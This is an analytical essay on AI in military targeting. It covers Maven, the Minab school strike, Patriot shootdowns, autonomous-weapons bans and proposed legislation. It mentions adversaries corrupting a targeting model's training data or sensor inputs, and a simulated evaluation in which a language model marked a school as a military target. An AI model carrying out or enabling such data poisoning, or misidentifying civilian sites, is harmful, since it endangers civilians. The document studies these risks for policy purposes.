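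According to Shabibi, who draws on Manson's book, Maven detected a vehicle that the military's human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Helicopters fired on the car, killing Barakat's friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. Barakat lost his right arm and some of the use of his left hand. The American military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. Nobody outside the military knew that AI had played a part until the book came out in 2026.

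The system apparently detected a real car on the road. If Barakat's account is right, a person made the error by treating the car as a threat. During a raid, a commander has good reason to fear that an approaching vehicle carries reinforcements. But the more vehicles a system finds, the more of these judgements the commander has to make, and a better detector doesn't improve them.

Still, without the software, the three men would probably have got home, unless someone else had noticed the car before it left the area. This is agenda setting in its simplest form. The software brought one car, carrying farm workers, to the attention of a commander who had little time to find out who they were. The same ability found the person in the bushes in Somalia and may have protected the soldiers there.

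A ban on autonomous weapons would not have applied at Barisha, because a human gave the order. It is also hard to think of a reasonable rule that would have forbidden the detection. It would be easier to require the commander to have some evidence about the car beyond its presence there.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, an American strike hit the Shajareh Tayyiba school in Minab. Iranian state media reported 182 deaths, 168 of them children, according to CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026). A United Nations mission reported 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Even the lower count exceeds the combined deaths from the Kunduz, Djakovica, Kabul and Belgrade embassy strikes.

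CNN's sources said that the Americans believed they were attacking a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the military force that answers to Iran's supreme leader. The Pentagon has not published its inquiry, so the account of how this happened depends on officials who spoke to reporters, mostly without giving their names. Put together, it runs as follows:

- The target database still classified the site as military.
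- The imagery behind the entry was seven years old.
- An analyst had noted the problem, but in a system that was not connected to the target database.
- Staff revalidated the target repeatedly and left the error in place.
- The people preparing the strikes bypassed warnings that could have stopped this one.
- Staffing cuts had left fewer people to check.
- American forces struck more than 1,000 targets that day.

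An official told CNN that the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps. *Pentagon probe finds ‘cascade of preventable failures’ behind US strike* (2026) comes from PressTV, an Iranian state broadcaster with a strong motive to make the United States look bad, but the phrase quoted in its headline fits what American officials have told American reporters.

#### The database and its replacement

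The entry was in the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), where the Defense Intelligence Agency keeps records of foreign military forces and installations. Each installation has an identification number, a location and a code for its type. Target folders draw on these records, so if a building is coded as a naval base, that label can carry over into every later document without anyone entering it again.

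MIDB is an old system that relies on analysts to enter and correct records by hand. The agency has been building a replacement, the Machine-assisted Analytic Rapid-repository System (MARS), to bring more sources together and use software to help keep records up to date, but it is behind schedule. The delay matters because a program that compared old entries with new satellite pictures might have detected that the naval base had become a school. In this respect, Minab supports using more AI in the analysis stage, provided somebody acts on what it finds.

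The analyst's note resembles the 1997 intelligence report that gave the Chinese embassy's new address. In both cases, someone in the government had the right information, but it never reached the record the planners used. At Minab the obstacle was at least partly technical, because the two systems were not connected. A targeting officer could have carefully checked everything on the screen without learning that the note existed.

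Repeated revalidation may have done harm as well as failing to help. Suppose staff approved an entry in 2021, 2023 and 2025, each time using the same picture from 2019. When the war began, the latest approval would have been only a year old, and a planner sorting the list by date of last review would have taken the entry for one of the more current ones. That makes it more dangerous than an entry with an equally old picture that nobody has reviewed since, because a planner could at least see that the second entry had been neglected. The Joint Chiefs' 2016 manual set a default of checking target graphics every five years in peacetime, so seven-year-old imagery should have prompted a new look before the war, unless a later edition relaxed the rule.

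The pace of the first day, a thousand targets in 24 hours or one every 86 seconds, probably explains less than it seems to. The error had been in the database for years, and staff had reviewed it in peacetime, when they had far more than 86 seconds. In September, critics told a hearing in Washington that AI may propose targets faster than people can authenticate them (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). In this case, the pace reduced the chance that someone would take a last look, and perhaps made people readier to pass over a warning.

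#### An inquiry that nobody outside has seen

After a notable strike, analysts normally assess the damage in three stages. The first two, which cover basic questions such as whether the bombs hit the intended target, took less than a week and indicated that the United States had hit the school. In the third, the Defense Intelligence Agency usually reviews all the relevant imagery and intelligence. CNN's sources said that by early July nobody had ordered this third stage. A US official replied that an independent investigation, announced in March, had replaced it because the offices that would normally conduct it might have had a role in the strike.

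That is a fair reason to keep those offices from judging themselves, but a weaker one for withholding what the investigators learned from officers who were still choosing targets. One source said that Central Command had "locked down" the interviews and allowed only a handful of officers to see them. If other entries in the database had the same fault, the staff using it in April were no better protected against it than the staff in February.

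The investigators gave Central Command their findings in April. Members of Congress demanded the release of the findings on 13 July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Three days later, a Defense Department official told CNN that the investigation was still going on. EconoTimes described the inquiry as unpublished on 23 October.

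### What part AI played

Officials who have talked to reporters disagree about how much AI had to do with the strike. The news site Semafor's sources blamed humans and thought AI was unlikely to make this kind of error. In September, Bloomberg reported that officials familiar with the unreleased review cited overreliance on AI, and that some staff had expected Maven to flag bad data. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target. Palantir denies responsibility for the data.

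Most of these claims can be true at once. People may have entered the wrong classification in the database, or failed to remove it. Software may then have used the database to propose targets, and staff may have assumed it would warn them if a record were out of date. In that case, humans made the original error and AI helped it go unnoticed. Palantir would be right that the data was not its own, but it sells software for merging intelligence, so it is reasonable to ask whether that software shows how old the intelligence is.

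Some later accounts have been less careful. A newsletter article, *The graders who used AI, the mathematicians called in to double-check* (Robinson, 2026), says that the Pentagon's inquiry "blames Palantir's Maven". But overreliance is a matter of how people use software, and it can happen even when the software works exactly as its makers intended.

How likely AI is to make such an error depends on the data it is given. A vision model given a recent picture of a school might well recognise it. But a program that ranks database entries has only the entry, so if the school is coded as a "naval base", the program will rank it as one.

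A November 2026 test of Claude Opus 5.5, one of the strongest models available, also makes it harder to believe that AI would have avoided the error. The evaluation company Vals showed the model an Iranian primary school in simulated targeting trials, and it marked the school as a military target in 69 to 72 per cent of them, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target* (2026). These trials can't show what happened in February, because they were simulations and used a later model. Dario Amodei has also said that Anthropic does not know whether the military used Claude in connection with the strike. In Bateman and Manson (2026), *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, Manson says that language models like Claude were speeding up the steps that lead to a decision in Iran, rather than finding the targets.

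The report that staff expected Maven to flag bad data is the most important detail in the dispute, if it is accurate. It describes an error of omission, the kind of automation bias that the experiment with West Point cadets did not test. Maven draws on scores of data sources, so an officer could easily suppose that it checks them against one another. That mistaken belief would remove a reason to ask how old the picture is. If that happened here, trusting Maven to catch bad data made the review worse.

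Maven's involvement in a mistaken strike is weak evidence that it caused the mistake. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), an article in Foreign Policy In Focus, puts the number of American strikes in Iran at 13,500 and says that Maven supported almost all of them. A system involved in nearly every strike will be involved in nearly every mistaken one, whether or not it causes any mistakes. Judging Maven's effect would require comparing the same targets prepared with and without it, and in this war hardly any were prepared without it.

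#### Crootof's case against blaming the software

Crootof, the legal scholar who attributed the Kunduz and Kabul strikes to confirmation bias, argues that the Pentagon, not AI, is to blame for preventable targeting mistakes. History supports her, because a stale database and circular checks also let an error through at Belgrade, 27 years before Minab. That error was publicly explained to the Pentagon, so it can't credibly call a similar one a surprise caused by new technology.

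Putting the blame there also directs attention to decisions that people could have made differently: how many staff to keep, how long to wait for MARS, how often to photograph the sites on the list, and how many of them to attack on the first day. If the official explanation were simply that the AI got it wrong, nobody would have to answer for those decisions, and the obvious remedy would be to buy a better system.

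The argument can make AI sound irrelevant, but that conclusion doesn't follow. The Pentagon also decided to rely on Maven, and that decision had its own effects. New software can change which mistakes people look for without relieving them of responsibility for their work. Even if the institution is responsible, it still matters whether the software led reviewers to check less.

Even if the error was entirely human, AI may also have contributed by increasing the number of targets struck. If CSIS is right that Maven made the pace of strikes ten times faster, American forces could have struck only 100 targets on 28 February without it. Had planners picked those 100 from the list at random, the school would have had a 10 per cent chance of being among them. The real chance may have been higher, because planners don't choose at random and might have ranked a supposed naval base near the top.

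A slower campaign might have reached the site a week later, with the same wrong code still in the database, and destroyed the building anyway. But after a week of bombing, most parents would presumably have kept their children at home, so far fewer people might have been inside.

This argument depends on the claim that AI produced the pace, and nobody has published figures that would show how much the software added to it.

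The Pentagon may well have records of how the school was chosen. Manson reports that defenders of these systems told her they could improve accountability, because every piece of data carries a tag that investigators can trace. If that is true of the version in use in February, the records should show whether Maven recommended the school, which entry the recommendation came from, what warnings appeared, who dismissed them and how many seconds each person spent. So far, this has not helped anyone outside the military. The records were no better for an earlier case in Iraq. Two years after Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student, died in February 2024, The Independent's *‘We want to use it for everything’* (2026) identified him as the first civilian known to have died in strikes that American officials acknowledged were AI-assisted.

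### What a ban would have changed at Minab

If a treaty banning autonomous weapons had been in force in February 2026 and the United States had fully obeyed it, the database would still have had the same wrong code, the analyst's note would still have been in the other system, and Maven could still have recommended the same site. In every account so far, people approved the target. David Petraeus, a retired general and former CIA director, said in October that he believes a human made the final decision, though he was not describing the inquiry's findings. No definition of autonomous weapons that governments are considering covers a strike that a person approves against a particular building.

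A supporter of the ban could rightly say that human approval is there to catch this kind of error and that the approval at Minab was a bad example of it, but a ban on autonomous weapons does not distinguish good approvals from bad ones. When Manson visited the people developing Maven Smart System in 2023 and 2024, they counted six points in the decision cycle at which a human was present. Computers were replacing people at three of them, and at one the human was becoming a supervisor. People still made the final decision to strike. Kraus quotes an officer from Manson's book who described his agreement with the algorithm as "Accept. Accept. Accept." A ban would permit all of this, along with everything that officials have described about Minab.

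Minab is stronger evidence than Belgrade that the people who approve attacks seldom correct what analysts give them, because at Minab they had several chances to do so over several years. It is weaker evidence about AI, because the incorrect record predated the war and probably Maven's recommendation, and the claims about overreliance come from unnamed officials describing a document that the public can't read. If the inquiry eventually finds that staff skipped a check because they thought Maven had done it, Minab will be the clearest known case of analysis software contributing to a massacre without controlling a weapon. If they would have skipped the check anyway, the school would probably have been hit even if the military had been using 1999 software.

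The ordinary law of war still applied. The United Nations mission cited grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, and that assessment did not depend on a definition of an autonomous weapon. The duty to do everything feasible to verify a target covers the use of an old photograph from a database as well as a pilot's decision. At Minab, the feasible step was apparently to take a new photograph or check the other system.

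## What a line at engagement protects

A ban on autonomous weapons would not have saved the school in Minab, but people have also died because a highly automated weapon misidentified a target. The best-documented cases involve the Patriot air-defence system. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorise the launch, while in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

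During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft and killed three airmen. Early on 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The screen showed it heading straight for the Patriot crew. The battery sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but got no reply, most likely because a power failure had disabled the Tornado's transponder without warning the airmen. The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire, and they shot the Tornado down.

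The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry, lists several causes. The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq might have, so a descending Tornado also fit them. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, which left the crew with a poor picture of the airspace. The Army had also trained them to react quickly and trust the system. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

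Commanders then had batteries keep their launchers on standby, apparently to allow a second look before anything fired. Hawley (2017), an Army psychologist who had worked on the Patriot for more than 35 years, writes in *Patriot Wars* that this precaution contributed to the next accident, in April. The system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist, an error investigators later attributed to electromagnetic interference. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for the missile and hit a Navy F/A-18 instead. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports the simpler official finding that operators at two batteries and a command centre all mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile.

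Hawley (2007) points out in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* that American Patriot units fired at 11 targets in that war, two of which (18 per cent) were allied aircraft. Allied aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so the batteries shot down only about one flight in 20,000. The share of bad launches was high because there were few real missiles to shoot at. For the same reason, a target list fills with innocent men when fighters are rare.

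The 41,000 figure comes from the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon. It recommended changing the Patriot's software, displays and training to give operators more control. It also called for reliable transponders, better links between air-defence systems and safe corridors for returning aircraft. The British recommendations dealt mostly with the Tornado's transponder and airspace planning. After the second shootdown, the Air Force took away the batteries' authority to fire on their own, even in self-defence, and they fired no more missiles in that war.

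These cases support rules for the engagement stage more than a ban. The British summary says that the crew that shot down the Tornado launched the missile themselves, so a person apparently chose to attack that target, though on bad information. The F/A-18 shootdown was closer to an autonomous attack because nobody knowingly decided to fire, but a treaty would probably allow missile defences under certain conditions. Part of the Tornado error also came from engineers who had set the criteria long before the war.

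Mistakes during attacks still happen. Toropin (2026) reports in *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* that an American aircraft shot down an American F-16 on 4 December 2026, and that Kuwaiti air defences had shot down three American F-15Es in March. He doesn't say whether automation played any part.

### Stopping an attack when the scene changes

Suppose that at noon a commander sends a loitering munition to search a valley for armoured vehicles, and there are no civilians in the valley. By three o'clock, families are fleeing along the road. A person who has to approve the attack at three can see them and refuse. The commander's judgement was sound at noon but is now out of date. Better intelligence at noon would not have helped much, because the families had not yet left home.

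Hawley's experience is the best objection to relying on that person. He considers people very poor at supervising automated systems, because they have to stay alert while nothing happens and then immediately understand an unfamiliar situation. The general who asked him to investigate the shootdowns described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley writes that an automated system with a badly trained crew is in effect fully automated.

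That is a stronger objection to a supervisor with a stop button than to a rule that someone must approve each target. If an operator is distracted or confused and does nothing, a Patriot in automatic mode fires and a Patriot in semi-automatic mode doesn't. Requiring approval makes holding fire the default, which protects people even when the operator isn't very good. It doesn't protect them if the operator approves everything. It can also lead to deaths when the threat is real, and Hawley himself favours a high level of automation against a large salvo of ballistic missiles.

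A ban on autonomous weapons wouldn't guarantee that a person checks the target just before impact. The definitions under discussion require a person to have chosen the target, but not to check it again. A cruise missile flying to approved coordinates, for example, may take an hour to reach a building that nobody is watching.

### Someone to answer for the attack

If an officer approved an attack on a particular building, investigators can ask what the officer knew about that building and why it seemed lawful to hit. If a weapon selected the building on its own, they can question only the commander who activated the weapon, perhaps hours earlier, and who did not know what it would attack. The commander is still responsible, and governments agree that nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine. But if the attack was a mistake, it is much harder to show that the commander should have foreseen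 it.

Having a person at the controls has not always meant that someone was held responsible for the result. American investigators concluded that the crew who shot down the Tornado had followed their procedures and rules of engagement, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). After the F/A-18 was lost, an Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer at battalion headquarters because he had not aborted the interceptor in flight. Hawley thought this unfair, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. A rule that requires a person at the end of the process can leave that person blamed for decisions other people made.

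Besides allowing punishment, accountability can help investigators learn what went wrong. The officer at headquarters could explain what he had meant by "ready", which revealed a dangerous mismatch between the order and the machine's setting. Investigators would have found this harder to learn from software logs alone. I expect the benefit to be smaller when an officer approves hundreds of targets in a day, because the officer may remember nothing about the one that turned out to be a clinic.

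### A limit on the number of attacks

Ten officers who spend five minutes on each target can approve 120 attacks an hour. To approve more, a force has to add officers or check each target less carefully. Five thousand autonomous drones would need none of the officers' time once somebody had released them, so an army could attack as many places as it had drones. A flaw in the drones' software could also cause the same mistake thousands of times before anyone noticed.

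Software that prepares targets has already loosened this limit. One Israeli officer said he spent 20 seconds on each junior target. At that rate, the same ten officers could approve 1,800 attacks an hour. If a commander approves a whole list at once, the limit almost disappears. An army could therefore comply fully with a ban while attacking at a pace that leaves no time for judgement.

Even so, 1,800 is fewer than 5,000, and people can refuse to work at that speed, complain about it or tell a newspaper. The limit will probably matter more as drones get cheaper, because armies will more often run out of people to approve targets before they run out of weapons. A ban keeps some of this restraint, but how much depends on how fast people approve targets, which the ban doesn't control.

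### The decision to kill

Many supporters of a ban believe that a machine should never make the final decision to kill a person, however accurate it is. Heller (2023), in *The Concept of "The Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, describes a version of this view in which a combatant who decides to use lethal force must suffer psychologically and risk sacrifice, neither of which a machine can do. Heller challenges this and other criticisms that depend on the weapon not being human. The philosopher Nathan Wood likewise argues that armies may sometimes use weapons that select and attack targets with no human watching. Schwarz and Renic (2025), in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, share Heller's commitment to restraint in war but disagree with him substantially about the benefits and dangers of these weapons.

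The disagreement is sharpest if autonomous strikes would kill fewer civilians, say 10 in a campaign where human-approved strikes would kill 30. Anyone who still insists on human approval accepts 20 more deaths for the sake of a principle, and the families of those 20 people could reasonably ask how that principle helped them.

A supporter of the ban could reply that people are owed more than accuracy. Most of us would object to a court that convicted defendants by computer, even if the computer made fewer mistakes than juries, because a person should consider each defendant's case. But by that principle, hasty approval seems nearly as bad as no approval, since an officer who presses "accept" without reading the file has not considered whether someone should die. People who hold this principle therefore have as much reason to go beyond the ban as to support it.

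### An act that a rule can define

A prohibition works best when people can tell whether someone has broken it. They can usually tell whether a person chose the target before the weapon attacked it. A ban on AI influencing that choice would soon cover nearly every attack, since software might have translated a phone call, sharpened a photograph or sorted a spreadsheet. Wood and colleagues compare AI to electricity or the combustion engine, following the defence analyst Paul Scharre, and urge regulators to name particular systems and uses instead.

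Autonomous weapons are also hard to define. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) notes that there is no accepted standard for determining objectively whether something is a fully autonomous weapon. Most scholars treat autonomy as a matter of degree. An operator can move the Patriot from one side of the line to the other by changing its mode, so an inspector would learn very little from looking at a parked launcher. Governments also have an interest in how the term is defined. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) traces the dispute over the definition to disagreements about which weapons a future agreement should leave alone.

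A line at engagement can separate most cases even if some are unclear. A drone that hunts for people on its own is clearly on one side and a rifle on the other. Intelligence analysis has fewer clear cases, which is a good argument against banning AI from it altogether. It is a much weaker argument against regulating particular steps, such as using a seven-year-old photograph to confirm a target, because those steps are quite easy to define.

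### How the risks compare

*Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), published by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), is the most direct comparison of the two technologies. It finds that they share many technical weaknesses. Both depend on good data, do badly in conditions their designers didn't plan for, and can fail in ways that are hard to predict or notice. An enemy can deceive both. Both also move some decisions earlier, to when engineers settle what counts as a target.

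The main differences concern what people do with them:

| | Autonomous weapons | Decision-support systems |
|---|---|---|
| Role in targeting | Carry out the attack | Inform decisions before, during and after it |
| How a wrong identification causes harm | Directly, unless something stops the attack | Only if a person accepts it and acts on it |
| What the user must judge | What the weapon will do once activated | How far to rely on the software's output |
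| Typical safeguards | Limits on targets, area and duration; a way to switch the weapon off | Ways to question, correct or disregard the output |

The difference between direct and indirect harm is important, but its size depends on how many errors the reviewers catch. Blanchard and Bruun warn that in the worst case, an operator who passively approves recommendations effectively turns the software into an autonomous weapon.

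They set out three options for governments. Adding decision-support systems to the existing talks on autonomous weapons would draw on ten years of expertise, but the software has so many uses that it could overwhelm the talks. A separate process could deal with the software properly, but it would take longer and might produce contradictory rules for borderline systems like the Patriot. Governments could also cover the software only within broader talks on military AI, which would be flexible but probably too general to address its particular risks.

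Blanchard and Bruun think the evidence could justify any of these, and recommend that governments consider whether they need a dedicated process. The comparison supports a more definite conclusion, which is that the usual safeguards for autonomous weapons would do little to fix a bad target list. Being able to switch off a drone doesn't help anyone discover that the barracks has become a clinic, so adding the words "and decision-support systems" to a ban would not be enough.

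### Whether restricting analysis could cost lives

AI might make analysis safer, in which case leaving analysis outside a ban would be an advantage. For example, Albergotti (2026) reports in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that satellite pictures of the school in Minab showed new walls and a separate entrance, and that even a scan of Iranian business listings turned up the school. Software could have searched such listings for every site on the target list, which analysts seldom have time to do.

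This is evidence of what software could have caught, but it doesn't show that software has saved lives. The Somalia study found no sign that Maven reduced civilian harm, but it couldn't determine whether it had. Blanchard and Bruun mention proposals to use AI to map critical infrastructure and improve estimates of collateral damage, but give no figures for deaths prevented. No good public measurement seems to show that AI-assisted analysis has reduced civilian deaths across a campaign.

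More accurate strikes can still kill more civilians in total if an army carries out more of them. If software halved the civilians killed per strike but led an army to carry out three times as many strikes, total civilian deaths would rise by half. Albergotti, who is fairly optimistic about the technology, similarly worries that automation could make deadly errors at scale.

The possible benefits are a sound reason not to ban AI from analysis, but they don't count against requiring staff to check how old a picture is, since software could help with the check. The same argument also makes the engagement line harder to defend, because someone could claim that a more accurate autonomous weapon would save lives. Supporters of the line need one of the other reasons to justify forbidding the weapon while allowing the software.

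### Distraction and unearned legitimacy

Critics also worry that a ban could make the analysis problem worse, partly by drawing attention away from it. Opinio Juris' *Do AI Decision Support Systems ‘Support’ Humans in Military Decision-Making* (2024) notes that decision-support systems were not a formal topic in the United Nations debate on autonomous weapons, because in theory humans make the decisions. The Institute for Ethics in AI's *Red Herring, Meaningful Human Control and the Autonomous Weapons Systems Debate* says Israel's Gospel system falls outside the usual definitions of autonomous weapons, although it raises comparable problems of control and accountability.

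Both points show that the talks left something out, but not that people would otherwise have dealt with it. Any distraction seems to have been limited, because discussion of other military uses of AI grew while the talks on autonomous weapons continued. According to SIPRI, policy discussions have expanded since 2023 to include targeting, planning and intelligence analysis, and reports from Gaza and Ukraine drew particular attention to decision-support systems in 2025. That year the UN secretary-general published his first report on military AI, and the General Assembly agreed to hold informal exchanges on it in 2026. Diplomats might have moved faster without the talks on autonomous weapons, but they might also have known much less about how people work with automated systems.

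The other concern is that a ban makes everything it doesn't prohibit look acceptable. Villar (2026), in *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line*, argues that Anthropic's refusal to support fully autonomous weapons seems to suggest that the central safeguard is the mere presence of a human who authorises an attack. An army could then defend a badly prepared strike by truthfully saying that a person approved it.

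This is plausible, but nobody seems to have shown that a ban has this effect. A survey experiment could test it fairly easily. Researchers could describe the same mistaken strike to two groups, tell only one of them that the army obeys a ban on autonomous weapons, and compare how justified each group thinks the strike was. The Israeli experiments on strike approval are related, but they tested the effect of the intelligence source, not of a ban.

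The nearest thing to evidence is Hawley's account of an older Pentagon requirement for "positive human control" of air defences. In his experience, the requirement had little effect on how the military built or used them, and officials confidently claimed to meet it even when the human was little more than "a warm body at the system's control station". This is one expert's view, and it concerns weapons rather than target lists, but it shows how a requirement for human control can reassure people even when humans have little control.

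### What remains of the claim that a ban "misses"

The weakest form of the criticism, that a ban doesn't cover the analysis stage, still holds, because every reason for drawing the line at engagement concerns what happens once a force is ready to attack. The strongest form, that a ban is worthless, is wrong, because requiring human approval can stop an attack on people who arrived after the analysts finished, and it keeps at least some limit on how many attacks an army can make.

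The middle reading, that a ban fails its purpose, holds only for some purposes. If the purpose is to reduce mistaken killings, a ban partly succeeds, because it helps with errors like an outdated judgement about a valley but not with errors like the one at Minab. The reading is most convincing if the purpose is to keep human judgement in real control, because a commander can obey the ban by signing a list without reading it.

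## Rules that would reach the analysis

Older law covers the analysis stage, which a ban on autonomous weapons does not reach. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target, to take feasible precautions to spare civilians, and to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes clear that the target isn't military. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) treats these duties as customary law, which binds states whatever treaties they have signed, and concludes that the use of outdated data in the Minab strike violated them.

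The weak point of these duties is the word "feasible", which roughly means practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones. If a commander chooses to attack a thousand targets in a day, the staff approving them can truthfully say that nobody had time to order a new photograph of each. If commanders can make a check infeasible by setting the pace, the duty shrinks as the software gets faster. It would make more sense to judge feasibility at the time the commander set the pace, rather than when an officer opened the file.

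The protocol also requires attackers to presume that a school, home or place of worship is civilian when it is doubtful whether the enemy is using it for military purposes. Like optional vetting, this rule helps only if somebody doubts the information in the file.

In *Proportionality under Pressure*, Dorsey (2025) worries that decision-support systems will reduce the proportionality rule, which forbids attacks that would cause excessive civilian harm, to a comparison of numbers. Armies already use a "non-combatant casualty cutoff value", a number of expected civilian deaths that affects how they judge a strike. If software estimates three civilian deaths and the cutoff is five, a busy commander may treat the strike as proportionate without considering it further.

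### The dispute over weapons review

Under Article 36 of the same protocol, a state that develops or acquires a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Lawyers disagree about whether this covers software that only recommends targets.

The argument against reviewing such software is that it injures nobody until a person acts on its output, and that an army would otherwise have to review its maps and spreadsheets too. The argument for review is that "means or method" must cover more than weapons, and a system that determines which buildings a commander considers is a large part of how a force fights. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to review decision-support systems on this basis. A workable test might be whether the software's output can put a person or place on a target list, which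 would include Lavender but exclude spreadsheets.

Even a compulsory review would miss later changes if it happened only once. Lawyers could approve a program at a strict threshold, and an officer could later loosen it. The program's data also ages. Lawyers would have to repeat the review whenever the threshold, the data or the type of target changed. Few governments publish their reviews, so outsiders could seldom tell whether this had happened.

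The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy covers decision-support software more plainly, because its description of AI includes software that generates recommendations. The United States launched it in 2023, and more than 50 governments have endorsed it. These governments agree that they should conduct legal reviews, have senior officials oversee high-consequence uses, test their systems, and train staff to resist automation bias. But the declaration isn't legally binding, sets no numerical standards, and has no inspectors. The strike on Minab, three years after the launch, suggests that the declaration guarantees little.

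### Proposals from researchers and campaigners

In a memo for IAPS, an American think tank, Rosen and Anderson-Samways propose extending Directive 3000.09 so that the Pentagon names one accountable person for each engagement in which AI proposed the target. They would also have operators carefully review every such target at each stage of the targeting cycle. Five ten-minute reviews for each of 1,000 targets would take 833 hours, and all five reviewers might read the same outdated record.

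They also ask for research on deliberate tampering, which the other proposals mostly neglect. An enemy could corrupt a model's training data or feed the model false sensor readings during a war. Reviewing files one at a time is a poor defence, because each forged report may look normal.

The campaign group Article 36 goes furthest. In *AI-based targeting in armed conflict*, the group calls on states to stop using AI to recommend targets until international rules exist. The group says these rules should prevent AI from being the primary basis for life-and-death decisions, let people refuse the use of their personal data, and make states disclose which AI targeting functions they use and what harm results.

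A halt is easy to state but would be fairly easy to evade, since a program could list "sites of interest" and leave an officer to call them targets. The right to refuse is also awkward in war, because fighters would refuse too. That right seems more practical as a limit on companies that sell phone location data.

Article 36 replies to claims of civilian benefit by saying that the pattern so far has been more attacks with scant human evaluation. That matches the reports from Gaza, but the Israeli army had also decided to attack junior militants in their homes. Stopping the software without changing that policy would have slowed the attacks but not ended them. A halt would also have left the wrong entry for the school in Minab in the database, and removed software that might have found the error.

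Dorsey and Bo mainly want regulators to stop assuming that a person at the end of the process will correct the software's mistakes. The Red Cross takes a middle position. In a 2024 article on its law blog, cited by Dorsey, Wen Zhou and Anna Rosalie Greipl accept that these systems can give valuable input on whether an attack on a person or object would be lawful, but insist that the systems should never replace human judgement. The principle is sound, but nearly every army would say it already complies, so the specific measures matter more.

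### Bills in the US Congress

Members of Congress introduced at least seven bills on military AI in 2026, and most focus on the decision to use force. The Office of Senator Elissa Slotkin's *Slotkin Legislation Puts Common-sense Guardrails on DOD AI Use Around Lethal Force* (2026) describes the AI Guardrails Act, which would ban autonomous weapons from killing without human authorisation and ban the use of AI to spy on Americans or launch nuclear weapons. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) describes a House bill that would ensure that a human makes the final decision. Neither description mentions the work that leads up to that decision.

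Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, a U.S. Senate bill, would cover the analysis by designating "intelligence fusion or target recommendation for lethal operations" as a high-consequence use of AI. Before the military could deploy such a system, an official at or above the level of an under secretary of defense, or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, would have to confirm in writing that staff had tested it under realistic conditions, completed a legal review, documented its known failures, and set up logs and monitoring. Congress would normally get 15 days' notice before the first deployment of each category of system. The bill would also prohibit most autonomous weapons, which shows that a legislature can restrict those weapons and regulate the analysis in the same law.

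Its main limitation is that officials would approve systems rather than individual targets. An under secretary could properly approve a fusion program in January, and in February the program could rank a school as a naval base because the government's record was wrong.

Responsible Statecraft quotes González, a defender of the bill, who called it misleading to say the bill would "prohibit" the military's use of AI. González is right about intelligence analysis, since the bill requires approval and testing but bans only a few uses, such as choosing nuclear targets.

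Parts of these proposals are in the annual defence bill. According to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026), the House version would require the Pentagon to extend Directive 3000.09 to AI systems meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions on using force. This is close to what Rosen and Anderson-Samways asked for. The Senate version covers military AI used in targeting and would require training in how to question and override it. But it defines human responsibility partly as the ability to supervise, intervene in or terminate the use of force, which does not address a bad target list.

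By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the 2027 defense authorization bill, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). Negotiators then have to agree on a single text, which usually comes to a vote in December or January.

Just Security finds two large gaps in the proposals. They barely address how AI introduces risk before anyone decides to attack, and they don't address the pace of operations at all. The first criticism is a bit harsh on Gillibrand's bill. Oliverio reports that witnesses at a September hearing told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control. In March, Human Rights Watch had asked for a hearing on how American forces tell civilians from combatants and what part AI plays.

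### Britain's Digital Targeting Web

Britain is building a system of this kind, so it could still add checks cheaply. The Digital Targeting Web is meant to link sensors, decision-makers and weapons across all the armed services. The government has pledged more than £1 billion and promised a first version in 2026 and the web itself in 2027, according to RUSI's *The UK's Digital Targeting Web*. The planners want to work "at a pace that overwhelms adversaries".

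A related army project, Asgard, gets its software through a framework that Computer Weekly identifies as Digital Decision Accelerators for Defence. Drone Wars' *Killing By Code* counts 26 companies with contracts for the "Decide" part of targeting. It also criticises the Ministry of Defence's promise of "context-appropriate human involvement" in systems that identify, select and attack targets as vague to the point of meaninglessness. As worded, the promise also doesn't cover most of what the 26 companies are building, because software that helps someone decide doesn't attack anything.

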